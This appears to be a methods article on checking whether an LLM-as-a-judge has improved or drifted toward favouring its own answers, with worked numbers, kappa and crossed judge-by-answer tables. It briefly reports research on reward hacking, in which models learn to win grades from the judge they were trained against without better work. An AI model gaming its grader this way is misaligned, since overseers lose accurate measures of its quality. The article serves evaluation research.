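# How to tell whether an AI judge is grading better or drifting toward its own taste

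## What improvement and drift would each look like

A developer can use a large language model to grade text by giving it a question and an answer, asking how good the answer is, and treating the reply as a score. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge is the model that grades, either a general chat model or a reward model (a network that outputs only a score). The answering model is the one whose answers it grades. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for using a judge: human grading is slow and costly, and an open-ended request, such as one for a travel blog post, has no reference answer that a simple program could check answers against.

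Each time developers replace or retrain a judge, they have to decide whether the new one is better. Its scores may look better because it recognises quality more often, or because it has come to favour answers like its own. Confusing the two can be a serious mistake. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on its own verdicts about school mathematics, with its step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were right stayed near 0.20.

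### How a judge reaches a verdict

In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same question or declares a tie. A developer can add a reference solution to either prompt, which is useful for mathematics. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, since ten answering models make 45 pairings and a hundred make 4,950. Single-answer grading requires fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected its scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

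The prompt tells the judge what to reward. The one in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It asks for a justification of up to 100 words and a closing line with the total. A small program, the parser, then reads the number from that line. The parser needs a fallback rule for malformed lines, and changing that rule can change the scores even if the judge stays the same. Scores can also vary by chance. Models usually sample their words, so the same answer may get a 4 on one call and a 3 on the next. Yuan and colleagues graded every answer three times and averaged the scores.

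Pairwise verdicts can also depend on the order of the answers. In a presentation flip, a judge chooses answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first. The standard precaution is to ask twice, with the answers swapped, but teams combine the two verdicts differently. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, also counted a win if the other order produced a tie. These two rules can produce different numbers of wins from the same verdicts.

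### Why judges change

The most common cause is a new model version. A team may switch deliberately, or the company that hosts the model may change the model behind a name. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) calls hosted judges "mutable instruments" because some vendors' model names are aliases that aren't guaranteed to point to the same model next month.

Teams also fine-tune judges by training them further on labeled examples of good grading. Yuan and colleagues began with answers that people had ranked. The rankings had no written justifications, so the team had a model write gradings and kept those whose scores matched the human ranking.

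Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call the resulting problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. If a score moves after a change of judge, the new judge may be more capable, or it may have different biases, fail on a different part of the test, or give replies that the parser handles differently. Accuracy alone cannot identify the cause.

### The self-rewarding loop

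The third cause of change is self-training, where the ambiguity is at its worst, because the judge helps to produce its own successor. Yuan and colleagues set out the best-known version in 2024. They took a pretrained model and fine-tuned it on human-written answers and on the gradings just described. The result was their first checkpoint (a saved version of a model at one point in its training) that could both answer and grade. Each round then went like this:

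1. A separate, fixed model writes new questions in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The current checkpoint writes four different answers to each question.
3. The same checkpoint grades all four.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the "chosen" one and the lowest-scoring the "rejected" one. If the scores are equal, the pair goes in the bin.
5. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones, turns the checkpoint into the next checkpoint.

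The first checkpoint's grades shape the second, and the second's grades shape the third, with no new human labels after the start. In the older method, developers train a reward model on human preferences and then freeze it. Here the judge changes every round because it shares its weights with the answering model, even though nothing in the loop trains it specifically to grade. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a step in which the model also evaluates its own grades. Yuan and colleagues hoped for a virtuous circle, but among the things they did not yet understand, they listed growing answer length and possible "reward hacking", where a model learns to get higher grades without doing the task better.

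Suppose the four answers to a question deserve 4.3, 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9, and the judge adds half a point to the weakest because it ends with a tidy summary. That answer now scores 4.4 and becomes the chosen answer, though a fair grader would have made it the rejected one. The gaps between four answers from one model are often small, so a modest leaning like this can decide many pairs. Training then makes tidy summaries more common in the next round's answers.

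Once every answer ends in a summary, the half-point the judge adds for one no longer separates the candidates, so this preference stops influencing the loop. It still affects the scores when the judge compares its own model's answers with another model's, and a team that watches only the loop could miss that.

The judge may also favor text because it is familiar. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) traces self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own text has low perplexity for that model because training made it likely to produce such text. If the judge rewards low perplexity, each round rewards whatever the previous round made familiar.

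*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler, related loop, in which the model samples several answers and rewards the most common one. Suppose it samples ten answers, of which seven give the same wrong answer, two are right and one is wrong in some other way. The rule rewards the seven and not the two, so nine of the ten answers get the wrong reward. If the seven had been right, all ten would have got the correct reward. The loop strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, whether it is right or wrong.

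The judge's leaning does not have to keep strengthening, because the training loop can stall and leave the judge with whatever leaning it has picked up by then. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training signal fades as the model's internal representations of chosen and rejected answers become more similar.

### Two hypotheses about the same change

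An AI judge is improving if it distinguishes better answers from worse ones more reliably, whoever wrote them. It is drifting toward its own taste if it increasingly favors answers that it wrote or that resemble its own, without getting correspondingly better at telling good answers from bad ones.

Improvement and drift can both explain the same observed change, and both can happen at once. A judge might get much better at spotting arithmetic errors over the same rounds in which it starts to favor its own phrasing. A judge can also choose its own answers without being biased, because strong models write good answers and a good judge should rate them highly.

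Some papers define self-preference as a bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), it means that a model scores its own text higher than others' although human annotators find the texts equally good. It is safer to use the term only for how often a judge chooses its own answer over another's, and to ask separately whether the choice was right. Chen and colleagues do this, distinguishing "legitimate" (earned) self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better, from "harmful" (unearned) self-preference, where it is worse.

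Improvement and drift would both lead a judge to choose its own answer more often when that answer is the better one. They differ when its own answer is worse, because an improved judge would then choose it less often than before and a drifting judge would choose it more often.

### Gold labels and held-out data

To find those pairs, testers have to know which answer is better without asking the judge. They use a gold label, a verdict they take as correct, which can come from people, a known answer or running code. Chen and colleagues used mathematics problems with known results, multiple-choice questions and programs that pass or fail their tests. To measure a judge's accuracy, they kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, so that style could not be a legitimate reason for the verdict. Essays and advice have no such check, so testers have to rely on human labels, although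 people disagree with one another and may well be swayed by the same polish as the judge.

The labels also have to be held out of training, because a judge that has trained on a test item may reproduce the verdict without being able to grade anything similar. Yuan and colleagues therefore split their human-ranked data into 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing. Zhou uses a "hidden anchor", an exact-match check on the final answer that is never shown to the judge or used in training.

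Selection can leak information too. If a team saves twenty checkpoints and keeps the one that scores highest on the test, part of that checkpoint's lead is luck. A sealed set is stricter than an ordinary held-out set because nothing in the training loop has access to its items and labels or can use results on them for selection.

### Three signs that settle nothing alone

Suppose a judge grades 100 pairs, each with one answer from its own model and one from a rival, and the gold labels favour its own model's answer in 80 of them. The judge's old checkpoint gives the right verdict 70% of the time, whichever model wrote the better answer. It therefore chooses its own model's answer in 56 of the 80 pairs where that is right and in 6 of the 20 where it is wrong, or 62 in all.

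**Higher scores for its own answers.** Suppose a new checkpoint is right 90% of the time. It chooses its own answer in 72 of the 80 pairs where that answer is better and 2 of the 20 where it is worse, for a total of 74. A checkpoint that has drifted might choose its own answer in 64 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, which also makes 74. The count rises from 62 to 74 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the judge has improved or drifted. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model could be right to choose its own answer every time against a much weaker rival. When the judge scores answers one at a time, higher scores for its own may have another innocent explanation, which is that it has become more lenient with everybody.

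**Greater consistency.** A judge can be consistent without grading well. The clearest example, from Norman, Rivera and Hughes's *Reliability without Validity* (2026), is a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first. It gives the same verdict every time it is run on the same pages, though it has judged nothing. Swapping the answers exposes that judge, but not one that always picks its own answer, which never produces a presentation flip because it picks the same answer in either position. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves quality alone and to change it when a small edit alters quality. Consistency bears only on the first requirement.

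**Closer agreement with its earlier verdicts.** The old checkpoint was wrong on 30 of the 100 pairs, so a successor that always agrees with it is wrong on the same 30. The improved checkpoint has to overturn at least 20 of the old verdicts to reach its new counts, while the drifted one can reach its counts by overturning 12. The improved judge could therefore easily agree less with the old verdicts than the drifted one does. Some agreement is expected in self-training anyway, since the new checkpoint starts from the old one's weights.

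### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge matches the gold labels, is a necessary measure, but it overstates how well a judge grades when one verdict is much more common than the other. If the gold labels favour the judge's own answer in 80 pairs out of 100, a judge that always chooses its own answer scores 0.80 without comparing the answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side returns each verdict. Then

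$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The old checkpoint's own answer wins 80% of pairs under the gold labels and 62% when the checkpoint is the judge. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, they would agree on the checkpoint's answer in 0.80 × 0.62 = 0.496 of pairs and on the rival's in 0.20 × 0.38 = 0.076. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is therefore 0.572. Observed agreement is 0.70, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572), or about 0.30.

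| Judge (invented numbers) | Chooses own answer when better (of 80) | Chooses own answer when worse (of 20) | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 56 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.572 | 0.30 |
| Improved | 72 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.644 | 0.72 |
| Drifted | 64 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.644 | 0.27 |
| Improved and drifted | 78 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.716 | 0.65 |
| Always chooses own answer | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.00 |

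The drifted judge agrees with the gold labels more often than the old checkpoint did (0.74 against 0.70) because it favors its own model's answers, which are better in most of these pairs. Kappa falls, as it should for a worse judge, but only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.27. Chance agreement depends on the mix of labels, so kappas from question sets with different mixes are not directly comparable.

The fourth judge's drift is harder to detect. Its kappa has more than doubled, and it is better at telling good answers from bad, but it now passes 8 of its own 20 worse answers, while the old checkpoint passed 6. Kappa doesn't show this because it counts mistakes in the judge's favour and mistakes against it together.

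## What to hold fixed when comparing two versions of a judge

The five judges in that table all graded the same 100 pairs, so any difference between their rows had to come from the judge. Real comparisons are often less controlled. If the new version also grades new answers or uses a reworded rubric, its figures can change for reasons unrelated to how well it grades.

A fair comparison has both versions grade the same fixed set of questions and answers, using the same prompt and rubric. Each version grades every pair of answers in both orders, and the same rule turns its two verdicts into a win, a loss or a tie.

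The prompt has to stay the same because two versions can react differently to the same rewording. Zhang and Yang (2026, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*) scored a frozen pool of machine-learning research proposals with an older and a newer version of three open-weight models. The newer Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores could not rank most of them. When Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the standard deviation of the newer version's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, while the older version's scores stayed the same. A team that reworded its prompt this way while switching judges would have underestimated how much worse the new version was at telling proposals apart under the original prompt.

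The parser can also distort the comparison. Yang and colleagues ran debates between pairs of judges, and their program counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 points between the first round and the last. The logs didn't record which replies were unreadable, so the team could not tell how much of the rise came from debating. In their main comparisons of adjacent judge versions, they used only items for which both judges returned a readable verdict.

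It also helps to have the same version grade the file twice, to see how much the results move when nothing has changed. In Zhang and Yang's tests, switching to the newer Qwen replaced 37% of the proposals in the top 30%. Scoring twice with the same version replaced about 25%, so much of the turnover was sampling noise.

Even when the answers are held fixed, comparing only the average scores can hide how a judge changed. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, much of which a team could correct by rescaling. The newer Gemma scored weak proposals lower than its predecessor did and strong ones higher, and the two effects nearly cancelled in the average. That looks more like improvement, since on a small set of proposals the gap between sound and flawed ones grew from 1.00 to 3.92 standard deviations. Mistral's average also moved toward leniency, which could be mistaken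 for a harmless change of scale without a look at the individual scores. The direction of change can also vary from one update to the next. Sunkavalli found that agreement with human essay scores rose at one Claude Sonnet update and fell at the next.

### The crossed table

In self-training the answers change along with the judge, and a team usually sees only the newest judge grading the newest answers. To separate the two changes, the team can save every checkpoint and have each one grade the answers of all the others. With three checkpoints the result might look like this:

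| Mean score out of 5 (invented numbers) | Round 0 answers | Round 1 answers | Round 2 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 judge | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Round 1 judge | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Round 2 judge | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The training loop produces only the diagonal: 3.2, then 3.8, then 4.5. Along the top row the judge stays the same, and the answers gain 0.3. Down the first column the answers stay the same, and the scores rise by 0.7 because the judge has changed. Write $S_{ja}$ for the score that judge $j$ gives to answers $a$. The rise along the diagonal then splits into three parts:

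$$S_{22}-S_{00} = \underbrace{(S_{02}-S_{00})}_{\text{new answers}} + \underbrace{(S_{20}-S_{00})}_{\text{new judge}} + \underbrace{(S_{22}-S_{20}-S_{02}+S_{00})}_{\text{new judge on new answers}}$$

Here 1.3 = 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.3. The 0.7, more than half of the apparent progress, is leniency toward answers that never changed. The last 0.3 arises because the round 2 judge scores the newest answers 0.6 above the oldest, while the round 0 judge scores them only 0.3 above. The newer judge may have detected real gains that the older one missed, or it may have come to favour the style that training made common. Testers can't tell which from scores alone. They need the same table with each judge's accuracy on gold-labelled pairs in place of its mean score.

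Even the top row is not a neutral measure of answer quality. The round 0 judge chose the training pairs for the model that wrote the round 1 answers, so the model may have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that get near-perfect scores from the judge they were trained against, even though a separate judge rates them poorly in some cases.

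A full table takes a lot of grading, since four rounds plus a starting checkpoint give five judges and five models, or 25 cells. Some teams run only one row or column. The training loop in *VeriFine* (2026) runs one row, in which a fixed judge built from human annotations grades each new model on a fixed set of problems while the training judge keeps changing. If the training judge's rewards rise but the fixed judge's scores don't, the training judge needs to be checked.

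In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of items that people have labelled. Changes in the product cannot affect those items, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has to come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. Li also tried the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. *J-Zero* (2026) likewise uses one fixed benchmark to test the judge from every round of self-training.

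A column of old answers can still miss a change that appears only on new ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, filled in a two-by-two table with gold labels. From the same base model, they trained one judge on answers from older, weaker models and another on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each test pair held a right and a wrong answer from a single model, and both columns used the same questions. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders, so a judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%. For Ministral-8B, on olympiad-style mathematics questions that were not in its training data, the results were:

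| Correct in both orders (%) | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on older answers | 56.41 | 54.86 |
| Judge trained on newer answers | 57.15 | 59.15 |

With 2,500 pairs per cell, each figure has a standard error of about 1 point. The retrained judge is clearly better on the newer answers, by 4.29 points, but its 0.74-point lead on the older ones could be chance. A team that tested only on old answers would have seen almost none of the benefit. The gain is real, because the labels come from known solutions, but it is mostly on the kind of answer the judge trained on. Singh and colleagues kept each judge's base model out of the pool of answering models, so the table can't show whether a judge favours its own answers.

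### One set of judges, three tests

The models in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) are long out of date, but the paper is still a useful case because the team tested the same judges in three ways and got conflicting results.

The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples. They then put the resulting model through four rounds of self-training, in two versions. The baseline was the self-rewarding loop with a correction for length, which chose the shorter answer when scores were close. The Meta-Rewarding version added a "meta-judge" step, in which the same model compared two of its own gradings of one answer and picked the more accurate one. Training then made gradings like the winner more probable. This judge training took place only in rounds 1 and 2. In rounds 3 and 4 the model trained on answers alone, as the baseline did in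 all four rounds.

For the test on fixed pairs, the original Llama model wrote two answers to each question, and GPT-4 compared them in both orders. The team kept the 170 pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times and had every checkpoint grade them.

For the self-selected pairs, the original Llama model wrote seven answers to each question, and the checkpoint under test scored them all. The answers it scored highest and lowest became the pair, and GPT-4 then compared the two.

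The third test used 580 answers to 190 questions. People had written and ranked the answers. Besides agreement, the team reported the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge puts the answers in the same order as people did, 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. In all three tests, each checkpoint scored every answer 11 times, and the team averaged the scores.

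| Checkpoint | Self-selected pairs, agreement with GPT-4 (%) | Fixed pairs, agreement with GPT-4 (%) | Agreement with people (%) | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 61.0 | 56.5 | 64.2 | 0.315 |
| After fine-tuning | 73.5 | 51.8 | 64.6 | 0.321 |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 59.6 | 58.0 | 65.0 | 0.298 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 60.0 | 53.4 | 67.2 | 0.347 |
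| Self-rewarding, round 3 | 72.7 | 55.9 | 61.6 | 0.251 |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 78.4 | 53.1 | 62.2 | 0.283 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 1 | 68.8 | 57.2 | 62.0 | 0.210 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 72.3 | 56.6 | 68.3 | 0.382 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 65.2 | 0.329 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 79.3 | 59.5 | 64.8 | 0.326 |

*Agreement figures leave out ties.*

Over four rounds, the self-rewarding judge's score on the fixed pairs fell from 58.0% to 53.1%, and its agreement with people fell from 65.0% to 62.2%. Its score on the pairs it selected itself rose from 59.6% to 78.4%, which on its own would suggest that it had become a much better judge.

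The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. The fine-tuned model scored 73.5% on self-selected pairs before any self-training. The first round lowered that to 59.6%, and the judge did not pass 73.5% until round 4. The rise is therefore 19 points from round 1 but only 5 from the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning had also moved the two GPT-4 measures in opposite directions, raising agreement on self-selected pairs by 12.5 points and lowering it on fixed pairs by 4.7.

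### Why a judge can look better on pairs it picked

All checkpoints are tested on the same pairs in the fixed column, but in the self-selected column each is tested on pairs it selected, and some pairs are much easier than others.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, measured how much easier it is to judge a pair when people's ratings of the two items are further apart. They had a small Gemma model compare 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated, showing it each pair in both orders. Among the pairs where the model chose the same argument both times, it chose the one people preferred 55.0% of the time when the ratings were almost equal and 93.3% of the time when they were furthest apart. A judge with those two success rates would score about 74% on an even mix of close and widely separated pairs. If only one pair in five were close,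 the same judge would score about 86%.

A judge that selects its own pairs can change this mix. Suppose six of the seven answers to a question are about equally good and the other breaks off halfway. One judge scores the six almost at random and sometimes puts a sound answer last. Another gives low scores only to obviously broken answers, so it puts the unfinished one last, and GPT-4 readily agrees. The second judge is better at spotting broken answers, but it may be no better than the first at comparing two finished ones, which is what most fixed pairs require.

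The judge may instead have come to rank answers mainly by length, in which case the two answers it selects will differ greatly in length. If GPT-4 also favors longer answers, it would agree with the judge more often even if the judge had not become better at assessing quality. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

The self-selected test is useful for checking whether the answers the judge scores highest are better than the ones it scores lowest, since the self-rewarding loop trains on those pairs. But a team needs the fixed pairs to find out whether the judge can grade answers it is given by someone else.

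The tie rule also has a large effect here. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gives a second set of agreement figures in which a tie counts as half. Let $a$ be agreement without ties and $A$ agreement with ties at one half. If a share $t$ of the pairs are ties, then $A = (1-t)a + 0.5t$, and so

$$t = \frac{a-A}{a-0.5}$$

In round 4 the self-rewarding judge had $a = 0.784$ and $A = 0.644$, so $t$ was about 0.49. The other checkpoints have similar values of $t$, so the headline figures omit roughly half of the self-selected pairs because they were ties. With ties counted as half, the baseline rises 9 points from round 1 to round 4 instead of 19.

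Dropping undecided pairs can raise a judge's score even when the judge stays the same. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested a Gemma model that was right on 78.5% of the pairs it decided, meaning those where it gave the same verdict in both orders. After the model had trained on its own rankings of its arguments, they compared the old and new checkpoints on the 6,433 pairs that both could decide. The old checkpoint scored 82.4% on that smaller set, almost 4 points higher than before.

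The new checkpoint scored 82.2% on the same pairs, a difference too small to matter. But the share of all 15,000 pairs that the judge could not decide rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. Accuracy on decided pairs alone would not show this change, so reports should give the share of undecided pairs with every accuracy figure.

### What 170 pairs can show

It would be tempting to read the fixed column as proof that the self-rewarding judge got worse, but 170 pairs are too few for that. If the true rate of agreement is $p$ and there are $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of the measured rate is

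$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{170}} \approx 0.038$$

or nearly 4 points. Without the ties it is slightly larger. For a difference between two such rates it is about 5.4 points, if their errors are independent. The baseline's fall from 58.0% to 53.1% is smaller than that. So is its fall from 58.0% to 53.4% in a single round. Meta-Rewarding's lead in round 4, 59.5% against 53.1%, is only a little larger. Since all the checkpoints graded the same pairs, a paired significance test could be more sensitive, but it needs the individual verdicts. With separate samples, a team would need about 800 pairs per judge for a 5-point difference to reach two standard errors.

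These judges also had little ability to lose. Allowing for the pairs dropped as ties, only Meta-Rewarding's rounds 3 and 4 scored more than two standard errors above chance (50%). Two answers from the same small model are often hard to tell apart, and an 8-billion-parameter judge mostly couldn't match GPT-4's choices between them.

The human column is based on more data, but less than the 580 answers suggest. Each question has about three answers, which form roughly three pairs, and those pairs share answers. A standard error of 2 points is therefore too low. Even using that figure, the baseline's fall from 67.2% in round 2 to 61.6% in round 3 is only about two standard errors of the difference. This is weak evidence of a decline, especially since it is the largest drop in the column.

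The Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with people most after round 2, its last round of judge training, with 68.3% agreement and a rank correlation of 0.382. After round 1, the correlation had been 0.210, the lowest in the table. With three answers per question and 190 questions, chance gives the average correlation a standard error of about 0.05, so the rise from round 1 to round 2 is probably real. The later drop to 0.329 and then 0.326 is within the noise. After four rounds, the judge agreed with people on 64.8% of pairs, about the same as the fine-tuned model's 64.6% before self-training. The team suggests that the gain faded because the model's own answers had moved away from the human-written ones in the test.

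The meta-judge also may not explain the whole difference between the two versions. The team used different length-control settings for them from round 2 onward and, in the first two rounds, kept checkpoints from different points in training. A cleaner comparison would have used the same length-control settings and checkpoint timing for both.

None of this shows taste drift. In the fixed and self-selected pairs, the original Llama model wrote both answers, so no checkpoint had to choose between its own answer and another model's. A judge could have developed a strong preference for its own writing, and it would not show up in any of these columns. Rising agreement on self-selected pairs, with flat agreement on fixed ones, is only weak evidence of improvement. To detect drift, the team would have needed pairs whose two answers came from different models, with a gold label for each pair.

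### Higher scores for the same answers

The team did find one clear change in the judge. When the meta-judge compared two gradings that gave the same answer different scores, the one with the higher score won 63.0% of the time in round 1 and 97.7% in round 2, so by then the meta-judge was in effect picking the bigger number. Its preference for whichever grading came first also grew, even though the team had swapped the order and weighted the results to counter it.

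Training on those choices taught the judge to give higher scores. The team had the judges grade seven answers per question from the original Llama model, which gives one column of the crossed table. Over two rounds of judge training, the mean score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. The answering model had not changed, so the rise came from the judge. In an ordinary training log, where the newest judge grades the newest answers, the rise would have looked like progress.

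Such general leniency is not taste drift. The rankings would stay the same if the judge added the same amount to every score, but it can't do that on a scale that stops at 5. If two answers deserve 4.2 and 4.8 and the judge tries to add 0.6 to both, they get 4.8 and 5. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, so ordinary variation between gradings can more easily reverse their order. The team reported that this crowding near the top made the judge less able to tell answers apart. It also noticed that the judge had begun to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, which partly relieved the crowding, although the rubric asked for whole points.

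Adding a second judge to evaluate the first does not remove the problem when the same model plays both roles, because whatever misleads it in one role can mislead it in the other. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of later work on the idea, still lists shared biases as an unsolved problem.

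## Agreement with held-out human judgments

For open-ended answers, a team needs gold labels from people, and more of them, on more current answers, than the Meta-Rewarding team had.

### Building the test set

The pairs should come from the answers the judge will grade, which in self-training means answers from the newest checkpoints. *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an older set can overstate a judge's agreement with humans. Its system, VeriFine, trains a model to reason about driving and uses a small judge to score the reasoning. On ordinary scenes, the first version of the judge had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores. The team then collected scenes that were still hard for the improved model, such as those with a pedestrian or an obstacle in the car's lane. On 218 of these, the same judge's correlation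 was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

An unchanged judge can agree less with people because the cases have changed, which Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call "judge drift" in *PromptOps*. In taste drift, the judge itself changes. Having the old judge grade the new pairs helps tell the two apart, since a change in the cases lowers the old judge's agreement too.

Some pairs should compare the judge's own answer with another model's, and the judge's answer should be the better one in half of them. The next section explains why. Raters shouldn't know which model wrote each answer. According to *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Answers that name the model that wrote them should be edited or left out.

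At least three people should rate each pair independently, with the answers in random order and before they see the judge's verdict. A single rating doesn't show how often other people would disagree with it.

The team then has to keep these labels out of the judge's prompt as well as its training. One of the methods that Kleinkop and colleagues tested has a model write twelve new rubrics, tries them and the old one on the same labelled cases, and keeps the best. Because those cases were used to choose the winner, its agreement has to be measured on fresh ones. The worked examples in a prompt can also affect the judge's grades. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts among these examples. Tilting them toward "yes" raised the measured accuracy of the graded answers by 26.8 points on one set of questions about videos, but did not improve the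 judge's agreement with people. An equal tilt toward "no" had no such effect.

### The human ceiling

Agreement between a judge and a person is difficult to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge reached a kappa of only 0.52 with an expert on one labelling task, but the task was also hard for people, and two experts reached only 0.54 with each other. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences between chat models in 68.34% of comparisons, which could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how often two people would agree.

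In the best-known comparison of an AI judge with people, Zheng and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to the MT-Bench questions. On first questions, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. On follow-up questions, also with ties included, they were 66% and 67%.

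GPT-4's result doesn't show that it judged better than people, because a judge can exceed the 81% agreement between people by voting with the majority. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. The most any judge can achieve is the agreement between individual raters and the majority verdict, which Zheng and colleagues put at 90% for first questions and 91% for follow-ups, and GPT-4 scored below both figures.

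A similar mismatch arises when a team scores the judge against a pooled label, such as a majority vote, and then compares the result with agreement between two individuals. Suppose each person picks the better answer 80% of the time and people's errors are independent. Two people then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. The majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, so a judge that is also right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agrees with it on

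$$0.8 \times 0.896 + 0.2 \times 0.104 \approx 74\%$$

of pairs. The judge is exactly as good as a person but appears to be 6 points better. A fair comparison would score a fourth person against the same majority, which also gives 74%.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that AI judges often seemed to match or beat people on pooled labels, but people were ahead overall on all three benchmarks when the human baseline was matched. The benchmarks included code summaries and descriptions of code changes. The paper also warns that apparent wins on contested items can be misleading. If a team selects the pairs on which three raters split two to one, human agreement is one third by construction, while a coin toss will match the majority half the time.

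*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 between its judges and the combined labels of five experts on three measures. Each is within the range for pairs of experts. The paper also reports the judges' agreement with each expert separately, from 0.66 to 0.88, which is fairer to compare with the agreement between two experts.

A judge can have a narrow taste even when its agreement with people is close to the human level. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judges agreed with people on whether an answer was correct about as well as people agreed with each other. But individual judges rejected 25–29% of the valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of the answers that people had simply marked correct. A team worried about taste drift should report agreement separately for valid but unexpected answers.

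### Pairs with more than one reasonable verdict

Some disagreement between raters is carelessness, and more ratings will average it out. But one person may value a short answer and another a thorough one, and neither is wrong. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such tasks indeterminate. They separate three sources of variation in the ratings: real differences in how people read the task, slips of attention, and the effect of making people choose one option when they find several reasonable. For each item,

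$$O = F(E\,\theta^*)$$

Here θ* gives the share of raters who, on careful reflection, would accept each set of options. The matrix E describes their errors, and F describes how they choose one option from the set they accept. A team that collects only forced choices observes O but wants to know θ*.

Suppose that out of 100 raters, 40 would accept only answer A, 20 would accept only B, and 40 would accept either. If everyone who would accept either chooses B when forced to pick, B wins by 60 votes to 40. A judge that chose A then disagrees with the gold label, although 80 raters would have accepted A and only 60 B. A new judge could gain or lose many points of agreement on such pairs by changing how it breaks near-ties, without getting better or worse at grading.

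The remedy is to let raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested this with nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with raters who had to pick a single verdict performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using ratings that allowed several.

Pairs where people accept either answer shouldn't count toward accuracy, but they are worth keeping. If a new judge starts favouring its own model's answers on these pairs, it is doing so for reasons other than quality.

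### Can the judge replace an annotator?

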